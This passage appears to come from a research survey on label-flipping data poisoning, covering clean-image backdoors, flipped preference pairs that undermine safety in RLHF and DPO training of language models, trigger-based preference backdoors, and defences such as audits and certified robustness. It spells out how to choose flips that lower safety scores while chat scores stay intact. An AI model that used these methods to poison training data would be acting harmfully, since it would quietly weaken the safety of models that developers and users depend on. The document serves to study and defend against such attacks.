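The attacks described so far are designed to raise overall error. FLIP, the label-only backdoor attack in *Label Poisoning is All You Need*, instead selects label flips that make training on clean images resemble the training of "expert" models on backdoored images.

Labels affect the direction and size of each training update, so a different combination of labels can give features in the same images different weights. FLIP starts with soft labels, which it can adjust gradually, so its search can use gradients. It then scores the images and converts the most useful soft labels into ordinary flips.

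The resulting flips may affect more than one class or use more than one new label. Dey and Islam repeated the attack with 1,500 flips, aiming to turn trucks into deer. Of the flipped images, 1,209 received the label "deer", and the others received whichever wrong class the experts preferred. In an attack designed to turn dogs into cats, all but one of the 1,500 flips used "cat", and 1,416 of them were on dogs.

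*Breaking the Stealth-Potency Trade-off in Clean-Image Backdoors with Generative Trigger Optimization* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) presents GCB, an attack that searches for a trigger a few label flips can plant easily, whereas FLIP starts with a trigger and searches for labels that will plant it. GCB's trigger is a variation that already occurs in the training images, such as a particular background colour. A generative model learns to produce images with and without this variation, and a second network learns to tell them apart.

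The attacker uses the second network to rank the real training images outside the target class, then gives the highest-ranked ones the target label. The victim's model learns to associate the variation with that label. After training, the attacker uses the generative model to add the same variation to a new image.

Xu and colleagues derive a lower limit on the attack success rate, 1 − δ − ε. δ is how often the model fails to assign the target label to real images with the trigger, and ε measures how much the generated images differ in distribution from the real images. If δ is 1% and ε is 2%, the attack succeeds at least 97% of the time. The attacker therefore needs a variation that the model learns reliably and the generator can reproduce accurately.

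On CIFAR-10, GCB achieved a 97.9% success rate after flipping the labels of 0.5% of the images outside the target class, which is about 225 images, or 0.45% of the whole set. Clean accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. When the attacker could see only 10% of the training data, the success rate was still 90.3%. These experiments gave the generator the true class of every image it altered, so an attacker who had to guess the class might do worse.

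Xu and colleagues report that, averaged over six datasets, including some on which FLIP failed, the attack often lowered clean accuracy by more than eight points before its success rate exceeded 50%. Their results are not directly comparable with Dey and Islam's, because Xu and colleagues required the trigger to turn every other class into the target, whereas Dey and Islam tried only to turn one class into another.

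Researchers disagree about how much a FLIP attacker needs to know about the victim's model. *Label Poisoning is All You Need* tested the attack on three datasets and four types of network, and describes it as robust to limited knowledge of the victim's architecture. Xu and colleagues found it highly sensitive to whether the attacker's models matched the victim's. FLIP may transfer well between some architectures and badly between others, so neither result necessarily applies to all networks.

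GCB's advantage also depends on the task. On one dataset of photographs with several labels each, an older attack called CIB succeeded 87.5% of the time, compared with 67.5% for GCB. However, CIB substantially reduced the model's performance on the source class, while GCB hardly affected it.

Researchers call FLIP and GCB "clean-image" attacks because the training images are unaltered. Relabelling a clear photograph of a truck as "deer" is still a semantic-inconsistent manipulation, however well the attacker chose it. So is GCB's relabelling of a clear image as another class because of its background. A few flips might fall on ambiguous images, but neither method selects for them. BadLabel's flips are even further from semantic-preserving, since it tends to assign the label that a trained network rates least likely.

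## Flipped preferences in language-model training

Much language-model training uses comparisons instead of class labels. An annotator reads a prompt and two answers and records which answer is better. An attacker flips this label by swapping the preferred and rejected answers without changing any of the text. Abbas, Awad and Tajeddine (2025), in *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?*, count such swaps as label flipping. *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms* (2025) uses the same term for an attack in which a training platform swaps the answers on a topic its operator chooses.

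### How comparisons train a model

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a developer uses the comparisons to train a reward model, a network that scores each answer. The developer then trains the language model to produce answers that score highly, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting version. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) omits the reward model and trains the language model on the pairs themselves, making the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one.

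Both methods usually rely on the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. If answers A and B have rewards r_A and r_B, the probability that an annotator prefers A is

p = 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

The probability p that one answer is preferred to another depends only on the difference between their rewards, which equals ln(p/(1 − p)). An answer preferred in 90% of comparisons therefore has a reward ln 9, or about 2.20, higher than the other answer's. Training minimises the cross-entropy loss on the recorded choices.

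### The effect of random swaps

Suppose an attacker swaps each pair with probability ρ. Annotators' true preference for A then appears in the data as

(1 − ρ)p + ρ(1 − p) = (1 − 2ρ)p + ρ.

*When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) gives the same formula for the more general case in which the flip probability varies from pair to pair. With p = 0.9 and ρ = 0.25, the recorded preference is 0.70, and the implied reward gap falls from 2.20 to ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. The same flip rate affects close comparisons differently from clear ones.

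| True preference for A | True reward gap | Recorded preference | Implied reward gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.525 | 0.10 |
| 0.90 | 2.20 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 0.745 | 1.07 |

The better answer still scores higher as long as the flip rate ρ is below 1/2, just as flipping labels at the same rate in two classes leaves the ideal boundary unchanged. But when ρ is 0.25, the gap between two answers' scores can't exceed ln(0.75/0.25), or about 1.10, no matter how bad the rejected answer is. A dangerous answer that almost everyone rejects therefore scores only slightly lower than one that is rejected nine times in ten.

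The compressed gaps also no longer add up. If A is 2.20 ahead of B and B is 2.20 ahead of C, A should be 4.39 ahead of C. After the swaps, the first two gaps are 0.85 each, but the gap between A and C is 1.07 rather than 1.70. No set of rewards fits all three comparisons exactly, so the reward model can only approximate them.

The harm to the language model depends on β, the strength of the penalty for departing from the starting version. If training reached its ideal solution, it would multiply the odds of A against B by e^(gap/β). With β = 1, the swaps cut this factor from 9 to 2.3. With β = 0.1, a value used in DPO experiments, they cut it from 3.5 billion to about 4,800, which would hardly change the answers users see. Real training stops far short of such factors, so random swaps can still do harm. Xu and colleagues cite an earlier finding that a 10% increase in the flip rate can lower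 a model's win rate (how often its answers are preferred) by 30%.

An attacker who concentrates the swaps can reverse a preference instead of weakening it. If the attacker swaps every pair on one topic, ρ is 1 for that topic, so a preference of 0.9 becomes 0.1 and the gap becomes −2.20. If the topic makes up 2% of the pairs, the attack needs a flip budget of only 2% of the whole set.

### Near-ties and plainly worse answers

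Suppose a user asks how to prepare for a job interview and gets two sound answers, one brief and one detailed. A competent annotator could prefer either, so both labels are in A(x), where x is now the prompt and its two answers. Flipping the preference from one to the other is therefore semantic-preserving. If one answer to a medical question recommends a lethal dose, labeling it as the better answer is semantic-inconsistent.

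In preference data, A(x) often contains both labels, because annotators disagree about comparisons much more than about what object a photograph shows. If their choices followed the Bradley–Terry model, a 10% threshold for acceptable labels would admit both choices for every pair with a reward gap of up to 2.20. A 30% threshold would still admit both up to a gap of 0.85. An attacker restricted to plausible labels may therefore be able to flip far more labels in preference data than in a set of digit images.

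Some of this disagreement comes from the question annotators are asked. PKU-SafeRLHF, a public dataset of about 330,000 comparisons, has separate labels for helpfulness and harmlessness. A refusal can be less harmful than the other response but also less helpful, so A(x) depends on which quality the annotator was asked to judge. If the instructions ask only for "the better answer", annotators have to decide for themselves how to weigh the two.

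Flipping a near-tie can still be useful to an attacker. In *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) analysed DPO for log-linear policies, simplified models that choose between answers using a weighted sum of fixed features. As in logistic regression, a flip shifts the gradient by a fixed amount, whatever the model currently predicts. The shift is β(ψ_A − ψ_B), where ψ_A and ψ_B are the features of the two answers.

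The size of this shift depends on how different the answers are, not on how strongly anyone prefers one of them. A brief answer and a detailed one may be equally good but have very different features. No one can judge an annotator from one such swap, but thousands of swaps toward the longer answer can train the model to favor length.

The same result limits what an attacker can do with a few flips. Yang and colleagues assume that each answer's feature vector has length at most 1, so one flip can shift the gradient by at most 2β. If G is the size of the clean gradient at the parameters the attacker wants, an exact attack needs at least G/(2β) flips. For example, it needs at least 200 flips when G = 40 and β = 0.1. The attack may need many more, or be impossible, because the attacker can only flip existing pairs, and the resulting shifts may not add up to one in the right direction.

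### Experiments without a trigger

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *RLHFPoison*, came close to testing plausible swaps. They aimed to make a language model with 7 billion parameters, LLaMA-7B, write longer answers, which would raise costs where providers charge by length. They used the harmlessness labels in PKU-SafeRLHF and chose which 5% of the training pairs to flip in three steps:

1. Keep only pairs in which annotators preferred the shorter answer.
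2. Of these, keep the pairs to which a clean reward model gives the most similar scores, up to 25% of the training set.
3. Flip the pairs with the largest difference in length.

After full RLHF training, the poisoned model gave a longer answer than the clean model, as the attacker intended, on 73.1% of test prompts. When the researchers picked the 5% at random after the first step, the figure was 57.1%. The share of harmful answers rose from 7.4% to 9.9% with the chosen flips and to 13.7% with the random ones.

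Leaving out the second step made the attack stronger but easier to notice. The model wrote longer answers on 82.4% of prompts, and 16.7% of its answers were harmful. Restricting the attacker to near-ties thus made the attack somewhat less effective, although the experiment doesn't show that annotators would have accepted the swapped labels. Wang and colleagues used a model's scores to find near-ties, and this scoring model agreed with the human harmlessness labels on only 69.9% of test pairs.

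A year later, Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) tried nearly the opposite selection rule on DPO in *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?* They trained a model on clean comparisons, then flipped the pairs in which it favoured the preferred answer most strongly. Many of the flipped labels probably contradict the content, since the model was confident in the original ones. The training data were 42,537 comparisons from Anthropic's harmlessness dataset.

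On Mistral 7B, flipping 25% of the pairs in this way did about as much harm as flipping 50% at random, which leaves no information in the labels. The linear classifier with two overlapping classes was similarly sensitive to flips far from its boundary. Pathmanathan and colleagues nevertheless consider flipping 25% of pairs impractical for a real attacker.

Flipping far fewer pairs can damage a reward model if the attacker picks pairs that matter for one behaviour. In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on about 102,000 safety comparisons, starting from the 1-billion- and 3-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.2. They found 32 safety-related features using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into interpretable features. They then flipped the pairs in which the preferred answer was most clearly safer by these features, for instance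 because it refused a harmful request.

This table shows the smaller model's scores on the safety and chat parts of RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, after Shi and colleagues flipped 5% of the training pairs.

| Pairs flipped | Safety score | Chat score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.3 | 89.4 |
| Random | 92.8 | 84.1 |
| Largest reward gap | 77.7 | 57.5 |
| Most clearly safer answer | 71.8 | 91.3 |

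Flipping the clearest safety pairs lowered the safety score by about 20 points without lowering the chat score, so a developer who checked only ordinary conversation would miss the damage. Flipping even 0.5% of pairs, or about 510, lowered the safety score to 83.1. The larger model's safety score also fell, from 94.9 to 75.1, when 5% were flipped.

Random flips left the safety score almost unchanged, as the Bradley–Terry calculation would suggest, because the test depends only on which answer scores higher. The paper also describes their effect on chat as minimal, but the smaller model's chat score fell by about five points. That model may have learned less about ordinary chat from the safety comparisons used for training, which would make its chat judgements easier to disturb.

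These flips are the clearest semantic-inconsistent manipulation in the three experiments. They also did the most damage to safety per flip, but the studies can't show whether flips that contradict the content are generally more efficient, because the attacks had different aims. Wang and colleagues wanted longer answers and tried to preserve safety, so pairs of answers that nearly tied in harmlessness were useful to them. Such pairs are almost useless for destroying safety, which was Shi and colleagues' aim.

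### Preference attacks with a trigger

Separating plain label flips from backdoors makes attacks easier to compare. In *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025) use "identity trigger" for attacks that leave the inputs unchanged and may change only the labels. Most poisoning attacks on language models instead add a trigger to the text.

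Pathmanathan and colleagues' best-known result, that poisoning 0.5% of the data is enough for an attack to succeed, comes from a backdoor attack. They added a trigger to the end of about 212 prompts and swapped the preferred and rejected answers. After five rounds of training Llama 2 7B, GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of the model's answers from 1 to 5. The rating was 3.42 when the researchers chose the pairs by the clean model's confidence and 2.26 when they chose them at random. Random selection needed 4% of the data to reach 3.43. A crowd worker who can only pick the better answer could not carry out this attack, because it requires editing prompts.

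Wang and colleagues built a backdoor without editing any text by flipping preferences only for questions containing "How". The resulting model wrote longer answers than the clean model on 70.2% of prompts with that word and 54.4% of prompts without it. Because "How" is so common, many users would trigger the backdoor by accident, which would help an attacker raise costs but make the attack harder to hide.

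A model can also learn a poisoned preference without acting on it reliably. In a backdoor experiment in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026), 10% of the DPO pairs favoured answers with a negative view of AI when the prompt was about AI. The models learned to give the attacker's preferred answers a higher probability than the rejected ones, but they produced such answers less consistently on new prompts. This may be because DPO rewards a difference between two answers, which it can widen by making the rejected answer less likely even if the preferred one remains rare.

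### Removing influential pairs

Wang and colleagues tried discarding the 5% of training pairs with the highest loss as a defence. The share of prompts with longer answers fell only from 73.1% to 65.3%, and harmful answers rose from 9.9% to 12.0%. An attacker who flips near-ties produces few pairs with an unusually high loss, so the filter may mostly have discarded unflipped pairs needed for training.

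In *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026), Yang, Xu and Lai remove the pairs whose flips could do the most harm, without trying to identify which ones an attacker flipped. They rank pairs by the size of β(ψ_A − ψ_B), which is the same whichever answer is labelled "preferred", so an attacker can't disguise a pair by flipping its label. If the attacker can flip at most K pairs, the defender drops the K highest-ranked ones. This helps most when the attacker has concentrated on those pairs, but it also discards unflipped comparisons between very different answers. The guarantees apply to log-linear policies, and the researchers have run only preliminary tests on small non-linear ones.

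### Commercial training

None of these experiments tested a company's own training pipeline. Most of the attackers could read the entire preference dataset, and Pathmanathan and colleagues' attacker also trained a clean copy of the victim's model. Knowing the victim's model matters because the most influential pairs differ between models. Llama 2 7B shared almost none of its top pairs with the other two models tested, while Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B shared 22% of their top 0.5%.

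He, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Faceted Studies on Data Poisoning can Advance LLM Development*, argue that research on poisoning often assumes this kind of access without justifying it. Large developers rarely publish their preference data, and they supervise annotators and clean the results. He and colleagues add that later stages of training can dilute poison from earlier ones, as when preference training weakens an attack on the stage before it. Flipped preferences enter during preference training, so they may have less subsequent training to survive. Experiments on public datasets cannot show whether flipped preferences would get past a company's quality checks.

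The models were also small, at 1 to 7 billion parameters in the main tests. Shi and colleagues measured only reward models and did not train a language model on the poisoned rewards. Wang and colleagues found that a reward model with higher accuracy on safety comparisons did not necessarily produce a safer language model, so we can't use a 20-point fall on RewardBench to predict how many harmful answers a language model would give.

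## Telling a flipped label from an honest mistake

An honest labelling mistake can look exactly like an attack, so someone checking a training set can see that a label is odd for its input, but not why it is odd. An odd label can also be correct, as when a photograph labelled "cat" shows an unusual cat. Any defence that acts on odd labels will therefore also affect some honest examples.

### How many wrong labels a dataset already has

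In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) estimated error rates in ten widely used datasets. They first used confident learning, which compares each recorded label with the predictions of a model that was not trained on that example. The method estimates how many labels are wrong, then flags that number of examples, starting with those where another class's predicted probability most exceeds that of the recorded label. Five crowd workers examined each flagged example, except in the two largest datasets, where only a sample was examined. The researchers counted a label as an error if fewer than three workers chose it.

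| Dataset | Estimated error rate | Share of checked flags that were errors |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 0.15% | 15% |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs, 10 classes) | 0.54% | 20% |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 2.90% | 55% |
| ImageNet (photographs, 1,000 classes) | 5.83% | 54% |
| QuickDraw (sketches) | 10.12% | 75% |

Most of these figures come from test sets, and they are probably too low because the workers saw only flagged examples. If CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images have the same error rate as its test images, about 270 of them are mislabeled by honest mistake. The GCB backdoor needed about 225 flips, which is fewer than this estimate. FLIP's 1,500 flips would raise the number of wrong labels more than sixfold. On ImageNet, an attacker could flip 3% of the labels and still add fewer errors than the dataset already contains.

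Honest errors also follow patterns that an attacker can copy. For instance, annotators are more likely to mislabel a tiger as "cheetah" than as "CD player", so an attacker's flips between similar classes look like ordinary mistakes.

The right-hand column shows how often an odd label is correct. On CIFAR-10, the workers upheld the recorded label for four in five flagged images. Northcutt and colleagues give examples from other datasets of images with odd but correct labels, such as a close-up of part of an old sewing machine, and a runway seen from inside a cockpit that is labelled as an aeroplane.

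Some counted errors are acceptable labels by the A(x) test. For 597 of the 2,916 errors in ImageNet, most workers said both the recorded label and the suggested one applied. Leaving these out would lower the error rate to about 4.6%.

### Human review

A competent reviewer can catch labels that contradict the content, and a small sample may be enough to reveal a concentrated attack. In the truck attack that Dey and Islam repeated, about 1,200 of the roughly 6,200 images labelled "deer" were trucks with flipped labels. A reviewer who checked 20 of those images at random would have a 99% chance of seeing at least one flip and would see about four on average. One truck among the deer could be an accident, but four would be hard to explain that way. A reviewer could check all ten classes this way by looking at only 200 images.

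GCB uses fewer flips and spreads them over many source classes. About 4% of the images in its target class would be flips, so a sample of 20 would contain at least one only 58% of the time. When a sample reveals an attack, the owner still has to find the other flips among tens of thousands of images, which usually requires software.

### Relabelling by nearest neighbours

Paudice and colleagues proposed a defence that corrects labels before training. For each training example, it finds the k most similar examples and their most common label. If the fraction of those k examples with that label is at least a threshold η, the defence assigns the label to the training example.

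Suppose an attacker has relabelled a spam email as legitimate, and seven of its ten nearest neighbours are labelled "spam". The rule restores the correct label if η is 0.7 or lower, but not if it is 0.8. With η at 0.7 or lower, however, the rule would also relabel a legitimate but unusual message with the same neighbours as spam.

The researchers tested the rule against their own greedy attack, with η = 0.5. After the attack flipped 20% of the labels, the defended classifier's error was close to its clean level on the breast cancer and Spambase data, and slightly higher on the digits. With no attack, the rule made the classifiers slightly worse. Large values of k worked better against many flips and small values against few, so the researchers chose k using 100 trusted examples. The training set also contained 100 examples, so the defender could have trained on the trusted ones instead. They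 did not report how well that would have worked.

The rule is designed for flips far from the decision boundary, where most neighbours have the correct label. Near the boundary, it can help the attacker. In the example with two overlapping classes, an attacker who flips slightly more than 3.5% of all labels can make class 0 the majority label everywhere between 0 and 0.80. With η = 0.5 and unlimited data, the rule then relabels every remaining class 1 example in that range as class 0, which changes another 9.7% of labels. This would move the LDA boundary from 0.15, where the original flips put it, to 0.73 and raise LDA's error from 16.1% to 21.8%.

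### Training methods that tolerate noise

Instead of correcting labels in advance, a developer can use a training method that gives less weight to suspicious ones. Many such methods treat a high loss as a sign of a wrong label. In the two-class example, a model that knew the true probabilities would have a loss of 6.0 on a flipped class 1 label at x = 3, which is easy to spot. At x = 0.4, the loss would be 1.17 for a flipped class 1 label and 0.37 for an unflipped one. But about 31% of the clean labels there are also 0 and have the same loss as the flipped ones, so the flips don't stand out.

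These methods work best when wrong labels are random. In *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020), Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues point out that an attacker can instead choose flips to exploit the structure of the learning algorithm. BadLabel did this to DivideMix, which had performed well on random flips.

Loss is also a poor way to find FLIP's flips, because the network learns to fit them. Dey and Islam calculated that a defender who removed 90% of the flips by discarding the highest-loss images first would also discard 14,382 unflipped images in the attack that turns trucks into deer, and 29,393 in the one that turns dogs into cats.

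### Guarantees for individual predictions

A certified defence guarantees that a particular prediction would stay the same if an attacker changed up to r training labels. It does not identify which labels were flipped.

The method of Rosenfeld and colleagues is based on a vote. Imagine training many classifiers on the same inputs, each with a random share q of the labels flipped, and letting them vote on a test example. Changing a few of the original labels has little effect on this noisy process, so it cannot overturn a large majority. If the winning class in a two-class problem receives a share p of the votes, the prediction is safe against r flips as long as

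r ≤ ln(4p(1 − p)) / (2(1 − 2q) ln(q/(1 − q))).

A prediction that wins 99% of the vote is safe against 19 flips when the noise level q is 0.4, but is not guaranteed to survive even one when q is 0.1. More noise usually makes the vote closer, though, so the defender has to find a balance. Because the researchers use a linear classifier whose prediction is a weighted sum of the training labels, they can calculate a bound on the vote without training many models.

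The guarantee covers any choice of flips, plausible or not, even if the attacker knows the whole system and picks different flips for each test example. It doesn't show that the prediction is correct, since a classifier that always gave the same answer would be perfectly robust. The guarantee holds only if the attacker's labels cannot affect how the classifier's input features are produced.

Rosenfeld and colleagues report certified accuracy, the share of test examples that a model classifies correctly and is guaranteed to keep classifying correctly after a given number of label flips. On 1,800 photographs of dogs and fish, 23 flips changed more than 99% of an undefended model's predictions, while the defended model had a certified accuracy of 81.3% against the same number. On CIFAR-10, certified accuracy was 50% at 175 flips, or 0.35% of the training set, and fell to chance at just over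 427. These limits are far below FLIP's 1,500 flips. The defence can also lower ordinary accuracy, which fell from 99.1% to 94.5% on the task of telling handwritten 1s from 7s.

Another approach is to divide the training set into separate parts and train a model on each. A flipped label then affects only one model's vote. If 100 models vote 60 to 30 for the leading class over the runner-up, with ties going to the leader, 16 models would have to switch for the result to change. The standard guarantee assumes that one flip can switch any model, so it covers up to 15 flips.

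*Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) replaces that assumption with a calculation of how many flips each model can withstand. If every model in the example needed at least four flips to switch, the vote would be safe against 63 flips. On CIFAR-10, the paper's method with ten parts guaranteed that the prediction for the median test example would withstand up to 26.5% more flips than the standard method did with 1,000 parts.

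Their calculation is exact for infinitely wide neural networks, which behave like a simpler type of model. *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* (2024) had already given exact guarantees for very wide networks, but Mohgaonkar and colleagues note that its method is practical only for a few hundred training examples.

### An audit without trusted data

Dey and Islam tested a defender that has only the images and their recorded labels. It has no trusted examples and does not know whether there has been an attack or which classes are involved. It scores every image, deletes the most suspicious ones, and trains a new model on the rest.

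The researchers compared two main ways to score an image. Neighbour disagreement is the share of an image's 20 nearest neighbours that have a different label. The prototype score measures how much closer the image is to the average features of another class than to those of its own. They also tested a variant of each score. In the prototype variant, the defender drops the 20% of each class farthest from its average and then recalculates the average, which reduces the influence of flipped images.

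The choice of features mattered more than the choice of score. In the attack that relabels dogs as cats, neighbour disagreement based on the poisoned network's features ranked a randomly chosen flipped image as more suspicious than a randomly chosen unflipped one only 54.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With features from DINOv2, a public image model trained without labels, it did so 96.7% of the time.

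To find out why, the researchers also trained the first network on clean labels. Its features then gave 99.5%, so training on labels can produce excellent features for this task. The poisoned network's features fail because training has already fitted them to the flipped labels.

This table compares the trimmed prototype audit, using DINOv2 features, with SPECTRE, an older defence that looks for unusual groups in the poisoned network's features. The figures are averages over three training runs.

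| Attack and defence | Images deleted | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck to deer, none | 0 | 89.5% | 99.7% |
| Truck to deer, SPECTRE | 10,000 | 90.9% | 1.0% |
| Truck to deer, prototype audit | 2,981 | 92.2% | 0.2% |
| Dog to cat, none | 0 | 89.3% | 94.7% |
| Dog to cat, SPECTRE | 10,000 | 89.1% | 51.3% |
| Dog to cat, prototype audit | 2,728 | 91.9% | 24.3% |

A network trained on clean labels reached 92.6% accuracy, so the audit recovered most of the lost accuracy even though it deleted many unflipped images. Each attack flipped only 1,500 labels, so at least 1,481 of the 2,981 images deleted in the truck attack were unflipped, as were at least 1,228 of the 2,728 deleted in the dog attack.

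If the defender knew where to set the cutoff, the audit could catch 90% of the truck flips while removing only 69 unflipped images. But finding that cutoff requires knowing which labels were flipped.

Dey and Islam also warn against choosing an audit by how well it ranks flips overall. In the dog attack, confident learning ranked a flip above an unflipped image 95.9% of the time, compared with 95.1% for the prototype audit. But when each audit was used to delete the same number of images, the attack success rate was 67.3% with confident learning and 25.7% with the prototype audit. The overall ranking includes many easy cases that no defender would delete, while the attack success rate depends on the few thousand images ranked highest.

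The experiments used one dataset, one type of network, one flip budget and one trigger that worked reliably. The audit may work less well on medical scans or satellite images because DINOv2 learned from web images that resemble CIFAR-10's.

### False alarms at a low flip rate

Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms when flips are rare. The truck attack flipped 3% of labels. Deleting every image whose label differed from most of its neighbours' labels would have removed 2,981 images, more than half of them unflipped. It would have removed 91.3% of the flipped images (about 1,370) and 3.3% of the unflipped ones (about 1,611).

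If an attacker flipped only 225 labels, or 0.45% of the set, a detector with the same two rates would catch 205 flips and flag 1,653 unflipped images, so 89% of its alarms would be false. With 50 flips, about 97% would be false. A clean dataset would still produce about 1,660 alarms, so the number of alarms would be little help in judging whether an attack had taken place.

The false-alarm rate might be somewhat lower in practice, since with fewer flips, fewer unflipped images would have misleading neighbours. Some of the "false" alarms would also be honest mistakes worth correcting. But if the roughly 270 expected honest mistakes were as easy to detect as the flips, the detector would find more of them than malicious labels.

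### Are plausible labels harder to detect?

A reviewer who judges one example at a time has no grounds to reject an acceptable label, so plausible relabelling is harder to detect in principle. A group of plausible labels can still look suspicious. If honest annotators split evenly between "4" and "9" on ambiguous digits, the chance that they would label 20 such digits all as "9" is about one in a million. But to notice this, a reviewer would have to pick out the ambiguous digits and know how annotators usually label them.

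The measured evidence is less direct. For every ordered pair of CIFAR-10 classes, Dey and Islam counted the images in the first class that could take the second class's label without conflicting with the labels of most of their neighbours. Of 5,000 dog images, 265 could pass as cats, but no truck images could pass as deer. The audit almost eliminated the truck-to-deer attack, but left a success rate of about 24% in the three attacks between similar classes, where 72 to 265 images could pass.

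This fits the idea that plausible flips are harder to catch, but the test relies on neighbours in DINOv2's feature space rather than human judgement. It also doesn't isolate plausible flips. The dog attack flipped 1,416 dogs, of which at most 265 could pass for the other class. Only one attack used a pair of classes with no images that could pass, although 29 of the 90 pairs have none.

Dey and Islam also tested an attacker who knows the prototype audit and avoids flips it would flag. The audit found only 1.4% of this attacker's dog flips, while neighbour disagreement found 58.5% of them. However, the attack was also much weaker. Its success rate was about 24% against the prototype audit and only four or five percentage points higher with no defence, compared with 94.7% for the original attack.

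### Honest clients with unusual data

In federated learning, the server cannot examine labels, so it has to judge each client as a whole by the model updates it sends. In *Defending against the Label-flipping Attack in Federated Learning*, Jebreel, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues (2022) look for signs of flipping in the network's output layer, which has one unit for each class. Under cross-entropy loss, each example contributes an error of pᵢ − yᵢ at the unit for class i, where pᵢ is the predicted probability and yᵢ is 1 for the recorded class and 0 for the others.

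Suppose the model gives an image of a 7 a probability of 0.8 of being a 7 and 0.1 of being a 1. With the correct label, the errors are −0.2 at the unit for 7 and +0.1 at the unit for 1. If the client has relabelled its 7s as 1s, the errors are +0.8 and −0.9. Relabelling reverses the signs at these two units and leaves the other eight errors unchanged.

The difference is easy to miss in a large network. In a CIFAR-10 test on a network with 11 million parameters, flipping cats to dogs changed the direction of one client's whole update by only 0.41 degrees, but changed it by 115 degrees for the parameters attached to the cat and dog units. Jebreel and colleagues therefore have the server find the two units with the largest gradients, sort the clients into two groups by those gradients, and discard the group that is smaller or more tightly clustered. The defence remained effective on digits,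 photographs and film reviews when up to half of the clients were malicious.

The procedure always discards one of the two groups, so it excludes honest clients even when nobody is attacking. This did little harm in the experiments, where source-class accuracy without attackers was about as stable as it was under plain averaging. But a few hospitals with similar, unusual patients could form the smaller and tighter group, and the model would then not learn from their data.

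When each client has examples of only one class, the server uses a different rule, which allows many groups and compares those that appear to represent the same class. The rule flagged no honest clients as malicious in a test with ten clients for each of the two classes involved in the attack. However, it treats a client that fits no group as malicious, so it would exclude an honest client that was the only one with a particular class.

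*AntiFLipper* uses a simpler signal, the shared model's accuracy on each client's own labels. Each client measures this accuracy and reports it to the server. Clients that have flipped their labels should report low accuracy. The server lowers a client's trust score by 0.1 times the square of its shortfall from the average, and excludes the client after its trust has been very low in six rounds. The method requires protected software on each device, because a malicious client could otherwise report a false accuracy.

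In the main tests, 40% of clients swapped the labels of all ten classes in pairs, such as 0 with 1 and 2 with 3. The server identified every attacker and excluded no honest clients, even when the mix of classes differed moderately between clients. In the CIFAR-10 test with mixed data, accuracy averaged 68.2% over the training run, compared with 51.0% for plain averaging.

An attacker who flips one class is harder to distinguish from an honest client with unusual data. Suppose the model is 90% accurate for 59 ordinary clients. Another 40 clients are attackers who each flip one class out of ten, which lowers their reported accuracy to 81%. One more honest client has data that the model often misclassifies, and reports 60%. The average across all 100 clients is 86.1%, so the honest client falls 26.1 points below it and each attacker falls 5.1 points below. Squaring these shortfalls makes the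 honest client's penalty about 26 times as large as each attacker's.

With 100 clients, each starts with a trust score of 0.01. If its accuracy stayed at 60%, the honest client would lose its entire score in two rounds and be excluded in the eighth, while the attackers would keep most of theirs. *AntiFLipper* acknowledges that an honest client with severely skewed or noisy data may look the same as an attacker, and it did not test stronger differences between clients. The server weights each client's model by its trust score, so once the honest client's score reaches zero, the shared model can no longer learn from the data on which it performed poorly.

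## Why label flipping serves as a baseline attack

A baseline attack is a simple attack that researchers run alongside others for comparison. A new attack should do more damage than the baseline, and a new defence should at least withstand the baseline. The most useful baselines need few resources, are easy to reproduce, work on almost any labelled data, and can be adjusted with a single number.

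Random label flipping meets all of these conditions. To flip 10% of the labels in CIFAR-10, a researcher picks 5,000 of the 50,000 training images at random and gives each a different label. This requires no gradients, no access to the model and no changes to the images. The greedy attack, by contrast, has to retrain the model for every flip it considers. Anyone with the same dataset, flipping rule and random seed (the number that starts the random draw) can reproduce the flips.

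Label flipping works on any labelled data because it leaves the inputs valid, whereas an attack that changes the inputs may not. *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* also tests an attack that alters network traffic measurements, and cautions that some of the altered measurements may describe traffic that nobody could send.

Researchers can raise the flip rate from zero, plot how quickly accuracy falls, and compare that curve with the damage from a more elaborate attack. Two of the optimised attacks on a linear SVM, for instance, did no more damage than random flips.

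### One flip rate, four attacks

The flip rate is only comparable between studies that use the same rule for choosing new labels. Four rules are common:

- **Random class:** each selected example gets any wrong label, chosen by chance.
- **Fixed pair:** examples of one class all get the label of one other class.
- **All to one class:** examples of every other class get the same target label.
- **Cyclic shift:** each selected example gets the next label in the list, and the last class gets the first label.

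Suppose a dataset has ten classes of 5,000 clear images each, and an attacker flips 3,000 labels, or 6% of the total. The attacker picks the images at random, in equal numbers from each class that the flipping rule affects. An ideal learner predicts the most common label for each kind of image, so it starts to fail when a wrong label becomes more common than the true one.

| Rule | Labels lost by each affected class | True labels left in those classes | Overall flip rate at which an ideal learner fails |
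|---|---|---|---|
| Random class | 300 | 94% | 90% |
| Fixed pair | 3,000 | 40% | 5% |
| All to one class | 333 | 93% | 45% |
| Cyclic shift | 300 | 94% | 50% |

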